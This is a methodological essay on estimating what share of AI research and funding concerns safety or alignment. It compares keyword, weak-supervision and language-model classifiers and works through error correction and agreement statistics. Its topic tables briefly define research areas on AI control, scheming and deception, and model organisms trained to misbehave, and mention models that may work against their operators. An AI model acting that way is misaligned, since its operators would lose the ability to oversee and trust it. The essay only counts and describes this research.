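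They then wrote 83 rules, which they call labelling functions. Sixty-nine looked for particular words, text patterns, places of publication or ranges of years, and the other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. Each rule could vote on an article or abstain. For instance, a rule might vote "safety" whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example". ETO kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time on the development articles. The average article got about five votes, and the rules disagreed on roughly a tenth of the articles.

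Software combined the votes into a "weak" label for each article, and ETO trained a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model, on these labels. The model can learn from words that no rule mentions. For example, if articles that the rules label as safety often contain "misspecified", the model can treat that word as evidence that an article is about safety. ETO then ran the model on all the English-language AI articles in its collection.

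A separate model first identifies which articles are about AI. ETO trained it on the subject tags that authors give their papers on a large preprint server. If it misclassifies a safety paper as engineering or philosophy, the paper won't count, even if the second model would have classified it correctly.

The results can also reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote the rules. ETO says it used publication year as one of its clues because safety research is a young field. This is reasonable for sorting individual articles, but if a rule makes older articles less likely to count as safety research, some of the measured growth may come from the rule. ETO doesn't document how much the year influenced the final model.

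ETO's model would probably not label the grid project as safety research. A rule for "operator override" might support that label, but only if someone had written one, and the words about storage and demand would make the project look like the many AI articles unrelated to safety. Rules about the place of publication would not apply, because a grant has none. ETO built its model for articles, so an analyst would have to label a set of grants before using it on them.

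### Language models that read abstracts

The newest method is to give a language model a plain-English definition of the topic and ask it to sort each paper. This method needs few or no labelled examples, and the model can use context to tell one meaning of "alignment" from another.

The AI Safety Research Tracker (2026) used a model called DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model read each paper's title and abstract and put it into one of four classes, which are nearly the same as Silva and Oduro's. The "general capabilities" class covers everything outside safety, ethics and reliability. The model then assigned every safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to it on a seven-point scale. The Tracker publishes the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so critics can look up individual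 decisions.

A separate step used the papers' full text to identify their affiliations and funders. A program searched the first page and the acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, a thank-you or just a mention. This division of labour is sensible because an organisation's name is much easier to search for than a topic.

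Silva and Oduro sorted papers from ten conferences in two stages. In the first, a language model assigned each of 69,290 papers to one of their four classes by main focus. They told the model to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because the second stage could remove papers that didn't belong but couldn't recover any that the first had dropped. The first stage kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 in the safety class and 5,202 in the ethics class.

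In the second stage, another DeepSeek model read these abstracts again with a prompt of about 4,100 words, including worked examples of difficult cases such as unlearning. It scored how central the safety or ethics concern was:

- 1 if the concern was a side note
- 2 if it was as important as the paper's other goals
- 3 if it was the main goal

Excluding papers with a score of 1 from the study reduced the safety class from 3,172 papers to 2,182. Using the long prompt only on papers that had passed the first stage cost about 81% less than using it on every paper.

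The second model could flag the first model's choice of class as wrong, but the study only recorded the flag and did not change the class. A safety paper that the first model had assigned to ethics would therefore stay there even if the second model flagged it.

Some analysts combine methods. Roytburg and Miller selected papers by keyword, then used a language model to judge whether each one's main contribution was to safety or ethics. This takes less computation than having a model read everything, but it misses safety papers that lack the keywords. ETO still uses weak supervision for safety, but uses a language model to find research on computer chips and on language models. The model summarises each abstract in one sentence, then classifies the summary. Aiken and colleagues report that this required far less hand-labelling. However, a one-sentence summary is likely to leave out anything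 secondary, and would probably omit the grid project's work on overrides.

A language model would easily recognise the last sentence of the grid summary as alignment research, but Silva and Oduro's first stage would probably still drop the project because its main focus is forecasting and storage. If the project did get through, it would probably score 1, because "We will also train it" sounds like a side note. The Tracker would most likely file the project under general capabilities. The problem is the question the model is given, and a prompt that asked whether any part of the work concerned alignment would probably find the project.

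### Main topics, multiple topics and fractions

With every method, the analyst has to decide how much of a document must be about a topic. ETO requires safety to be the main subject, so a short "impact assessment" at the end of an unrelated article is not enough. Silva and Oduro also accept documents in which safety is one of two equal goals. A plain keyword search includes any document that mentions the topic. The choice matters a lot, since nearly a third of the papers in Silva and Oduro's safety class dropped out at the second stage.

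A related decision is whether a document can belong to more than one topic. Under single counting, each document goes to its main topic only. The topics then add up to 100%, but smaller parts of mixed projects vanish. Under multiple counting, a document counts in full under every topic it covers. The smaller parts become visible, but the topics can add up to more than 100% and each one looks bigger than it is. Fractional counting divides each document between its topics. For grants, the calculation is:

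share = sum of (each grant's money × fraction of its work on the topic) ÷ total money

Suppose a funder spends €100 million on AI research. Ten of its projects are like the grid controller and cost €2 million each, and it funds no other alignment work.

| Way of counting | Alignment funding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Single (main topic) | €0 | 0% |
| Multiple (every topic in full) | €20 million | 20% |
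| Fractional (a quarter of each grant) | €5 million | 5% |
| Fractional (equal split between two topics) | €10 million | 10% |

The third row is the closest to the truth, but funders rarely publish how a project divides its effort. Analysts who want fractions often have to split the money equally between topics, which in this case doubles the true amount. Where most projects are mixed, I expect it is safest to publish both the single and the multiple count, since the true figure should usually lie between them.

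The last decision is how much of each document to read. Silva and Oduro used only the title and abstract, up to 2,000 characters, so their figures describe what researchers choose to emphasize. Full texts contain more evidence but also more passing mentions, so they work badly with a rule that accepts any mention. They are also hard to get. ETO's collection has full texts from only two of its sources, and about half of its 280 million articles across all fields of science don't even have an abstract.

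### What changes for grants

Grant summaries describe planned work, and researchers write them to win funding. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, cite evidence that promotional language in applications is associated with getting funded. If a funder announces that it wants alignment research, some applicants will use the word "alignment" for work they would have done anyway.

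Nananukul and Kejriwal used a language model to sort 58,746 projects from the 2025 records of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. The records had no standard label for AI, and the researchers decided against simple keyword matching because medical abstracts often mix the language of statistics, bioinformatics and AI.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given each project's title, abstract and list of terms, and instructed to select only projects in which developing or applying AI was a substantive part of the work. It selected 9,363. With a second prompt, it then labeled each of these by what the project used AI for, what kind of data it used and which disease it concerned, choosing from fixed lists. A project could have more than one use for AI. Discovery applied to 44% of the AI projects, prediction to 37% and combining data to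 26%.

The fixed lists worked less well for diseases. The model put 41.5% of the projects under "Other", and the researchers had to revise the categories to get this down to 17.7%. The subjects they recovered from "Other" included chronic pain and autism. Alignment projects could easily end up under "Other" in a government's AI portfolio if the list has no category for them.

The NIH also has its own category for machine learning and AI, which gives a much smaller count. *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023* (Le, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,449 active projects in that category in 2023, up from 1,229 in 2019. At the same rate of growth, there would have been about 5,800 by 2025, well below the language model's 9,363. Growth may have sped up after 2023, but the language model probably also used broader criteria.

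What to count as one grant is also less obvious. Le and colleagues added up direct costs, overheads, subprojects and supplements, and so got higher totals than the NIH publishes. They counted active projects, so a five-year grant appears in five annual counts. Eweje and colleagues left out subprojects. They also left out training awards and research inside the NIH's own institutes, because records of these often don't describe a focused area of study. A similar rule would exclude a fellowship programme for future alignment researchers.

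Some of the best grant records are confidential, so the OECD's method sends search programs to the funding agencies, which can run them on their own records and return only the results. Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, tested the OECD's keyword method on 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. They counted both projects that develop AI and projects that use existing AI tools to do something new in another field. To identify the projects' subjects, they used topic modelling, in which a program groups documents by words that tend to occur together. The team then combined the groups by hand into 21 topics under five broad themes, such as AI techniques and medical applications. None of the five themes is safety. The method can supply the AI total needed to calculate alignment's share, but identifying the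 alignment projects would take another round of sorting.

Researchers could also say what their own projects are for. In *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on researchers' judgements of how relevant their work was to the United Nations' development goals, then applied it to the OECD's collection of grants, where one project can serve several goals. The same approach might help with alignment, because the grid team knows better than any outside reader how much of its work concerns overrides. It would be less reliable if the researchers expected their answers to affect their next grant.

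## How the sorting is checked and a share corrected for error

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a paper that is off topic (a false positive) or miss one that is on topic (a false negative). Analysts measure how often each happens by comparing the classifier's labels with labels that people assign by hand. They mainly use three measures:

- **Recall** = on-topic papers flagged ÷ all on-topic papers
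- **Precision** = on-topic papers flagged ÷ all papers flagged
- **Specificity** = off-topic papers left unflagged ÷ all off-topic papers

Medical researchers, who have the same problem with screening tests, call recall "sensitivity".

### Why a rare topic is easily overcounted

Suppose a collection contains 10,000 AI papers, of which 200 are about alignment, and a classifier sorts them with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98.

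| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Off topic | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 356 | 9,644 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 356 of 10,000 papers, so alignment's share appears to be 3.56% when it is really 2%. Only 160 of the flagged papers are about alignment, a precision of 45%. Precision is this low even though the classifier wrongly flags only 2% of off-topic papers, because there are 49 times as many off-topic papers as on-topic ones.

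When the topic is common, the measured share is too low instead of too high. If 2,000 of the 10,000 papers were about alignment, the same classifier would flag 1,600 of them and 160 others, giving a share of 17.6% instead of 20%. Precision would rise to 91%. A precision score therefore can't be carried over from a collection where the topic is common to one where it is rare.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate the true share at which overcounting turns into undercounting. They studied language models that grade other models' answers, but the same arithmetic applies here. The turning point is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, which in this example is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%. This classifier will overcount any topic whose true share is lower.

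### The correction

An analyst who knows a classifier's recall and specificity can work backwards from the observed share to the true one. The flagged papers consist of the on-topic papers that the classifier caught and the off-topic papers that it flagged by mistake:

observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

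observed share = (recall + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

The analyst then solves for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected share is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 ÷ 0.78 = 0.02, which matches the true 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

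The difficulty is that the analyst never knows the specificity exactly, and for a rare topic a small error in it changes the answer a lot:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.2% |
| 0.98 | 2.0% |
| 0.97 | 0.7% |
| 0.96 | −0.6% |

The corrected share in the last row is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical testing, points out that the formula gives a negative result whenever the observed share is lower than the false-positive rate. Errors in the recall estimate matter much less here, since using 0.70 or 0.90 instead of 0.80 changes the corrected share only to 2.3% or 1.8%.

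A poor classifier also makes the correction unstable. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, this happens when recall + specificity − 1 is small. If recall and specificity were both 0.60, the analyst would divide by 0.2, which would multiply any error in the numerator by five.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Suppose the analyst estimated specificity from 500 hand-labelled off-topic papers and recall from 100 on-topic ones, and treats the 10,000 papers as a sample from a larger literature. The 95% interval for the true share then runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%. The usual sampling interval around the uncorrected 3.56% is much narrower, from about 3.2% to 3.9%, but it excludes the true share.

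The same formula multiplies the uncertainty about specificity by the square of the off-topic share, and the uncertainty about recall by the square of the on-topic share. With a true share of 2%, these weights are 0.96 and 0.0004. Hand-labelling 5,000 off-topic papers instead of 500 would therefore narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 2.7%, while labelling more on-topic papers would hardly change it. Analysts mostly need to label ordinary irrelevant papers, though they naturally prefer ones that look relevant.

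The correction also depends on the error rates being the same in the hand-labelled set as in the full collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. On hand-labelled pairs, the model caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied the correction to 65,704 pairs and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled data and error rates, so that their intervals reflected uncertainty in both. Their hand-labelled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and they describe the assumption that the error rates carry over to such pairs as plausible but untested. Testing a classifier on papers and then using it on grant summaries requires a stronger assumption.

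### Levels and trends

A classifier with constant error rates can misstate a topic's share and still show whether that share is growing. Suppose alignment's true share doubles from 1% to 2%. The classifier in the example will show a rise from 2.78% to 3.56%. That rise of 0.78 percentage points is close to the true rise of one point, but a reader who calculates the growth rate will get 28% instead of 100%, because false positives inflate both figures.

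Error rates may also change over time. If the true share stays at 2% but specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.97, the reported share rises from 3.56% to 4.54%, again an apparent growth of about 28%. Such a fall is plausible for alignment research, because papers on ordinary chatbot training now use terms that once belonged to a small field. An analyst reporting a trend therefore needs hand-labelled papers from both early and late years.

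### How accurate is ETO's 2%?

ETO required each labelling rule to reach at least 74% precision on the development articles. That figure doesn't describe the final classifier, which had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on a separate validation set, according to ETO's documentation. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 76.3%, and the average of the F1 scores for safety and non-safety articles was 82.5%.

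ETO doesn't report specificity, but these four scores are enough to estimate it. If ETO averaged the two F1 scores in the usual way, about 31% of the validation articles were on safety and specificity was about 87%. Specificity must be higher across the whole AI literature, at least about 98%, because ETO flagged only about 2% of all AI articles. At a specificity of 87%, it would have wrongly flagged about 13% of them.

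This is likely because ETO's hand-labelled articles included recent ones from safety-relevant conferences and workshops, so many of the irrelevant ones were probably close to safety research. An article on the general accuracy of image classifiers is harder to reject than one on predicting crop yields.

As a result, the published scores can't reliably correct the observed 2% share. If recall is 79.8% in the wider literature, the true share would be 1.3% with a specificity of 99% and 2.5% with perfect specificity. Multiplying the observed share by precision and dividing by recall gives 1.8%, but this is valid only if precision is the same in the whole literature as in the validation set. Safety articles are much rarer in the whole literature, which lowers precision, but the irrelevant articles there are easier to reject, which raises it. Nobody has published which effect is larger.

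Human disagreement adds to the uncertainty. Other researchers at CSET independently labelled 256 of ETO's articles and agreed with the original label 75% of the time. A classifier that reproduced one person's labels perfectly could therefore still differ from a colleague's labels on about a quarter of the articles. ETO says that there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether a particular article is AI safety research, and it tells readers to treat its figures as estimates. The 2% is better read as a few per cent at most, under a broad definition.

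### Comparing two models

*Whose Safety?* reports more detailed checks. Silva and Oduro had a second language model, Gemma 4 26B, repeat both stages of their classification on samples of papers, using the same prompts. They then measured how often the two models agreed, weighting the results to represent all 69,290 papers.

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two labellers who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

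kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Silva and Oduro follow a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect.

In the first stage, the models screened papers for inclusion in the study as safety or ethics research. Their results matched for 98% of papers, with a kappa of 0.89. The second model would have kept 12.5% of the papers instead of 12.1%.

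In the second stage, the models judged whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay. They agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46. The reason is that most papers passed. The study's own model passed 77% of them, and the published figures imply that the second model passed about 91%. Two models that labelled papers at random at these rates would agree about 72% of the time:

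0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 0.72

Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46, which means the models achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

Silva and Oduro also report Gwet's AC1, a statistic that has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. It uses the average proportion of papers that the two labellers passed, here about 84%:

chance agreement = 2 × 0.84 × (1 − 0.84) ≈ 0.27

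This gives an AC1 of 0.79. AC1 is useful because kappa can fall sharply when one label dominates, even if two labellers rarely disagree.

Kappa is the better warning here, though, because the two models agreed well about which papers to keep but badly about which to remove, which was the purpose of this stage. Out of every 100 papers, the study's model rejected about 23, and the second model rejected only eight or nine of those. The choice of model also affects the final share. If the second model's pass rate had applied to all the papers that reached this stage, safety and ethics together would have made up about 11% of the collection instead of 9.2%.

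The size of the trend also depends on this stage. Silva and Oduro compared the yearly shares before and after it and found that the later series was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower every year. They conclude that the growth they found is not an artefact of a generous first stage. This holds for the direction of the trend, but the size of the increase differs greatly between the two series. Safety's final share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, roughly a 13-fold increase. Adding 1.5 to 2 points to both figures gives a rise from about 2–2.5% to about 8%, only a three- or fourfold increase. The 13-fold figure therefore relies heavily on the label that Silva and Oduro call their weakest.

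### One author's verdicts

One of the two authors then read the titles and abstracts of the papers on which the models disagreed. There were 131 disagreements on 124 papers, and the author sided with the study's label in 96 of them, or 73%. This figure combines several different questions, some of which concern how papers discuss race. Only 64 disagreements were about whether a paper belonged in the study:

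| Question | Disagreements | Author sided with the study |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper at the first stage? | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Central enough at the second stage? | 34 | 29 (85%) |

The second row supports the stricter of the two models on the question where they agreed least. In the first row, the author preferred the second model more often. In all 18 errors, the study kept a paper it should have dropped, such as one on bias in the statistical sense or on the security of narrow models. Silva and Oduro had designed the first stage to err toward keeping papers.

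Silva and Oduro make clear that the 73% does not estimate the classification's accuracy, because it covers only the papers on which the two models disagreed. Both models read the same abstracts with the same instructions, so a badly worded rule could easily mislead both. Suppose they agree on 980 papers out of 1,000 and a person settles the other 20. If both models are wrong about 3% of the papers on which they agree, about 29 errors will go unchecked. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this gap. Checking a random sample of the papers on which the models agreed would have helped to close it.

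The study also had only one human judge, who had helped design it, so nobody knows whether another person would have made the same decisions. ETO's experience suggests a second judge would have disagreed fairly often.

Finally, the confidence intervals in *Whose Safety?* cover sampling error but not classification error, as the paper acknowledges. Silva and Oduro collected every main-track paper they could find from ten conferences over six years, so sampling error hardly affects statements about those conferences. For such statements, classification error is the largest source of uncertainty and sampling error is the smallest.

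Silva and Oduro also compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's. The share of matched papers that both studies placed in safety or ethics ranged from about 97% at FAccT, an ethics conference, to 37% at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Correcting for recall and specificity cannot remove disagreement that comes from different definitions.

### A parallel from the Sustainable Development Goals

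Efforts to identify research relevant to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) show how much serious classifications can differ. The 17 goals include ending poverty and acting on climate change. Universities want to show that they contribute to the goals, so several organisations have built competing methods for finding the relevant papers.

Armitage, Lorenz and Mikki compared two of these methods in *Mapping scholarly publications related to the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020). They wrote search queries for six goals at the University of Bergen and ran them on the same database as the publisher Elsevier's queries. For each goal, fewer than 25% of the papers found by either method were found by both. Yet the Bergen queries had a precision of 80% to 97% when the researchers checked samples of 30 papers per goal, which shows that a precision check reveals little on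 its own.

Much of the disagreement was about what counted as relevant. For the goal on oceans, Elsevier accepted any paper that used the word "marine", while the Bergen team wanted papers on the specific targets under that goal. The choice of method changed the ranking of countries for every goal, including oceans, where nine countries changed position.

Purnell (2022), in *A comparison of different methods of identifying publications*, compared four methods of identifying papers on the climate goal. The methods returned similar numbers of papers, but with little overlap. Two analysts could therefore report the same share for AI safety while describing largely different research. Purnell deliberately did not say which method was most accurate, because that would have required a correct set of papers to compare them with, and choosing that set would have raised the same questions.

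Some of the differences in such studies could come from databases covering different journals. Ottaviani and Stahlschmidt (2024), in *On the performativity of SDG classifications in large bibliometric databases*, ruled this out by using only the 15.5 million papers that appear in all three of Web of Science, OpenAlex and Scopus. Of the papers that at least one database's method assigned to a given goal, all three methods assigned only 1.3% to 7.2% to it, across the five goals studied. For every goal, at least 73% of the papers were assigned by just one method.

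Expert labels can help to compare methods once the experts have agreed on an interpretation. *Using novel data and ensemble models to improve automated labeling* (Wulff, Meier and Mata, 2024) tested seven labelling systems on three sets of texts that experts had labelled by hand, and found considerable differences between the systems. It also tried combining them, since different systems may make different mistakes. But neither combining systems nor improving them can settle a disagreement about what a goal means. A 2020 Leiden Madtrics blog post, *Consensus and dissensus in ‘mappings’ of science for Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*, gives the example of whether nuclear research contributes to clean and affordable energy.

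I expect classifications of alignment research to overlap more than the SDG classifications did, because many alignment researchers say what problem they are working on. The SDGs are political aims, and a paper on soil chemistry may help to end hunger without mentioning it. Broad AI safety is closer to the SDG case, because its boundary also depends on interpretation.

### A minimally adequate validation

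An analyst who wants to publish a share should first write a definition and have at least two people apply it independently, without seeing the classifier's labels. They should label the same kind of documents as those in the final count, such as grants for a count of grants. The analyst should then publish the full table of agreements and disagreements so that readers can calculate kappa, AC1 or another measure of agreement.

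The sample should include papers that the classifier rejected as well as papers that it flagged, chosen at random from each group. In the example at the start of this section, the labellers might read 300 of the 356 flagged papers and 2,000 of the 9,644 others. The analyst can then estimate the share directly:

true share = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × proportion of unflagged papers that are on topic

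This would put alignment's share of those 10,000 papers at 2%, give or take about a third of a percentage point. At two minutes per abstract, each labeller would need about two working weeks. This method is much more efficient than estimating specificity from a separate set of papers, and it doesn't require error rates to be the same in both collections.

To report a trend or compare countries, the analyst needs a sample large enough to check each period or country separately. The published interval should include classification error. The analyst should also apply at least one rival definition to the same papers and report both totals and the number of papers that both definitions include.

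Outsiders could already do much of this for ETO's figure, because ETO publishes its AI safety label for papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. Anyone can draw a random sample of flagged and unflagged AI papers and read them.

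## What share of published AI research is about safety

Estimates of safety's share of published AI research range from 0.3% for 2019 to 8.3% for 2026. Both figures come from the AI Safety Research Tracker, which covers three leading machine-learning conferences. ETO's well-known estimate is 2%.

| Series | What counts as safety | Set counted | Years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first edition | Broad, including robustness, explainability and bias | About 1.2 million AI articles in English | 2017–2022 | About 2% (30,000 articles) |
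| ETO, second edition | The same | AI articles in English, total not given | 2018–2023 | About 2% (45,000 articles) |
| The Tracker | Frontier safety | 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | From 0.3% to 8.3% |
| *Whose Safety?* | Frontier safety | 69,290 papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | From 0.5% to 6.4% |

ETO uses by far the broadest definition of safety research, yet its share is the lowest of the recent figures. A broader definition should give a higher share, and it does when the figures cover roughly the same years.

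### Years and denominators

The two conference series were both very low until 2023 and then rose steeply:

| Year | The Tracker | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2021–2022 | 79 of 9,672 (0.8%) | 126 of 16,935 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
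| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) | – |

ETO's second edition covers papers only through 2023. Through that year, frontier safety made up about 0.9% of papers in each conference series, less than half of ETO's 2%. Most of the puzzle therefore comes from comparing ETO's figure for 2018–2023 with conference figures for 2025 and 2026.

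The denominators also differ. Under a definition as broad as ETO's, safety's share of papers at the ten conferences would have been well over 2% even before 2024. Silva and Oduro found that 5–7% of accepted papers were ethics research and that close to 40% of those were about fairness, so fairness papers made up at least 2% of the total. Adding frontier safety brings the share to about 3%, before counting any work on robustness or on explaining narrow models.

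ETO's share is lower because its denominator covers AI research of every kind, published almost anywhere. *The state of global AI research* puts the total at about 1.2 million articles for 2017–2022, of which 32% were about computer vision and 15% about robotics. Dividing 30,000 by that total gives 2.5% rather than 2%, because the 2% is a rounded figure.

The second edition's figures are harder to reconcile. Its 45,000 safety articles would be 2% of 2.25 million AI articles. But if AI research had kept growing at the average rate ETO found for 2017–2022, the total for 2018–2023 would have been only about 1.4 million, and safety's share about 3%. ETO may have added many AI articles to its collection, or AI research may have grown unusually fast in 2023. ETO's post gives no total, and the 2.25 million comes from dividing rounded figures, so it is not a reliable count of AI research.

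The leading conferences publish a small part of this literature. The 999 safety papers that the Tracker found for 2026 are 8.3% of the papers at their conferences, but they would be 0.25% of all AI articles if the world produced 400,000 a year. The conference figure is more useful for learning what prominent machine-learning researchers work on, while ETO's better describes AI research as a whole, including the many articles that apply existing methods to medicine or farming.

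A third measure is safety's share of citations. ETO reports that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. If safety makes up 2% of articles, it therefore receives about 3.5% of citations.

Choosing the wrong denominator can also produce a misleading finding. In Silva and Oduro's study, safety made up 3.7% of papers at the three ethics conferences and 3.1% elsewhere, so it was slightly more common at the ethics conferences. Yet they describe these conferences as venues that safety research "barely enters", because 97.1% of safety papers appeared elsewhere. That figure reflects the conferences' small size, since 97.5% of all papers in the study also appeared elsewhere.

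### How fast the share has grown

The Tracker's figures show safety's share rising 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. The 2019 count is only nine papers, so if the language model missed another nine that year, the true rise was about 12-fold. The rise from 2020 to 2026 is also about 12-fold.

The same problem explains an apparent disagreement between the two series. Between 2020 and 2025, safety's share rose about 13-fold in *Whose Safety?* and less than ninefold in the Tracker, yet the two series never differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Both shares were below 1% in 2020, so a small difference between them that year produces a large difference in the growth rate. The increase in percentage points, which is between five and six in both series, is a better summary.

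The Tracker's overall figure of 4.2% for 2019–2026 is too high for the early years and only half of the latest figure, because about 91% of its safety papers date from 2024 or later. The missing NeurIPS papers for 2026 probably matter less, because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers in the past.

Some of the growth reflects a change in what machine-learning researchers study. *Whose Safety?* counts attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on chatbots as safety research, so a researcher who worked on the first in 2020 and the second in 2025 has moved into safety without necessarily becoming more worried about AI. Nobody has measured how often this happened, but the topics that grew most are consistent with it. Research on attacks, defences, alignment training and threats rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, and Silva and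 Oduro link this shift to the arrival of chat models.

They also report that safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers against 1,213. A lead of 69 papers is too small to rely on, given how often their two language models disagreed about which papers to keep. At the seven conferences that do not specialise in ethics, safety had a much larger lead, with 1,255 papers against 836.

Even this larger lead depends on how safety and ethics are defined. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, which many people would not think of as ethics. Excluding those papers would widen safety's lead. Counting work on chatbot bias as safety instead of ethics would also widen it, but counting work on explaining decisions as ethics would narrow it.

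### From "safety" to "alignment"

A reader who wants alignment's share, and not that of frontier safety as a whole, has to choose among the Tracker's 17 topics. The choice changes the answer by a factor of three or more:

| Topics counted | Papers | Share of 55,794 |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 topics | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Six alignment topics plus interpretability | 1,353 | 2.4% |
| Six alignment topics: alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming and deception, agent foundations, control, model organisms | 696 | 1.2% |
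| The same without alignment training | 239 | 0.4% |
| Scheming and deception, control, model organisms | 48 | 0.09% |

Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Control covers methods for using a model safely even when it may be working against its operators. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result.

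Interpretability is the largest uncertain case, with 657 papers. Some help researchers look for hidden goals, while others study how a small network does arithmetic and may never help with alignment. Counting all of them as alignment research roughly doubles alignment's share.

How alignment training is classified matters almost as much, because it accounts for 457 of the 696 papers in the six alignment topics. Someone who regards most of it as ordinary product development would put alignment's share closer to 0.4% than to 1.2%.

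These shares cover all eight years. If the mix of topics in 2026 had matched the mix for the whole period, the six alignment topics would have made up about 2.5% of papers that year. This is only a rough estimate because the mix has changed over time.

### Common and rare topics

The same few topics dominate both conference series:

| Topic | The Tracker, 2,328 papers | *Whose Safety?*, 2,182 papers |
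|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | 35% |
| Alignment training | 20% | 18% |
| Red-teaming | 12% | 19% |
| Adversarial robustness | 13% | 6% |
| Safeguards | 9% | 6% |
| Scalable oversight | 7% | 5% |

The two series report different shares for red-teaming and adversarial robustness, but in each series the two topics together make up 25% of safety papers. Both topics involve attacks on models, and the classifiers probably sorted papers between them differently. A small change in a classifier's prompt could therefore produce an apparent boom in red-teaming.

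The topics with the fewest papers included control (nine in the Tracker and two in *Whose Safety?*), model organisms (five and three), biological risk (three and one) and the welfare of AI systems (two and one). There were more papers on scheming and deception (34 and 14) and on tests for dangerous capabilities (55 and 11).

Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks used to argue publicly for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers. Their figures show that few papers have one of those risks as their main topic. But they count each paper under only one topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception may appear under interpretability. The safeguards category, with 124 papers, can also include work on preventing dangerous misuse.

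The conferences are also a poor place to look for these topics because much safety research appears in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which neither series includes. Control and model organisms are young subjects whose researchers often publish online first. Low counts show that these subjects have a small presence at the main conferences, but not how many people work on them.

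A falling share can also make a stable topic seem to be disappearing. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations "almost disappeared", citing its fall from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Those percentages correspond to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the topic stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew.

Most of the research, whatever its topic, involves measuring models. About 94% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* rely on automated metrics, and 38% examine the inner workings of a model. Only 11% of the abstracts mention harm to people or social groups. That share ranges from 2% for interpretability to 46% for auditing, so the overall figure depends largely on how many interpretability papers there are.

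### How independent the two conference series are

The close match between the Tracker and Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because they used very similar classes and topics. The Tracker's safety class is "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)", and the one in *Whose Safety?* is "AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment". Their reliability classes also have nearly the same name. All 17 of the Tracker's safety topics are among the 19 in *Whose Safety?*, which adds only auditing and the evaluation of harm and trustworthiness.

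The similarity between the two schemes suggests a common source or some borrowing, but it is not enough to establish whether either group adopted the other's scheme. Silva and Oduro say they adapted their topics from research agendas by Anthropic and the Singapore Consensus, and they do not cite the Tracker. Those agendas could explain some of the shared topics, but they less obviously explain the matching class names.

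Both groups also used versions of DeepSeek V4, so the models may well make the same mistakes. The groups classified many of the same papers too, since the Tracker's three conferences supply 59% of the papers in *Whose Safety?*. The two groups' totals for those conferences are identical in 2020, 2022 and 2023, which is expected because both collected public lists of accepted papers.

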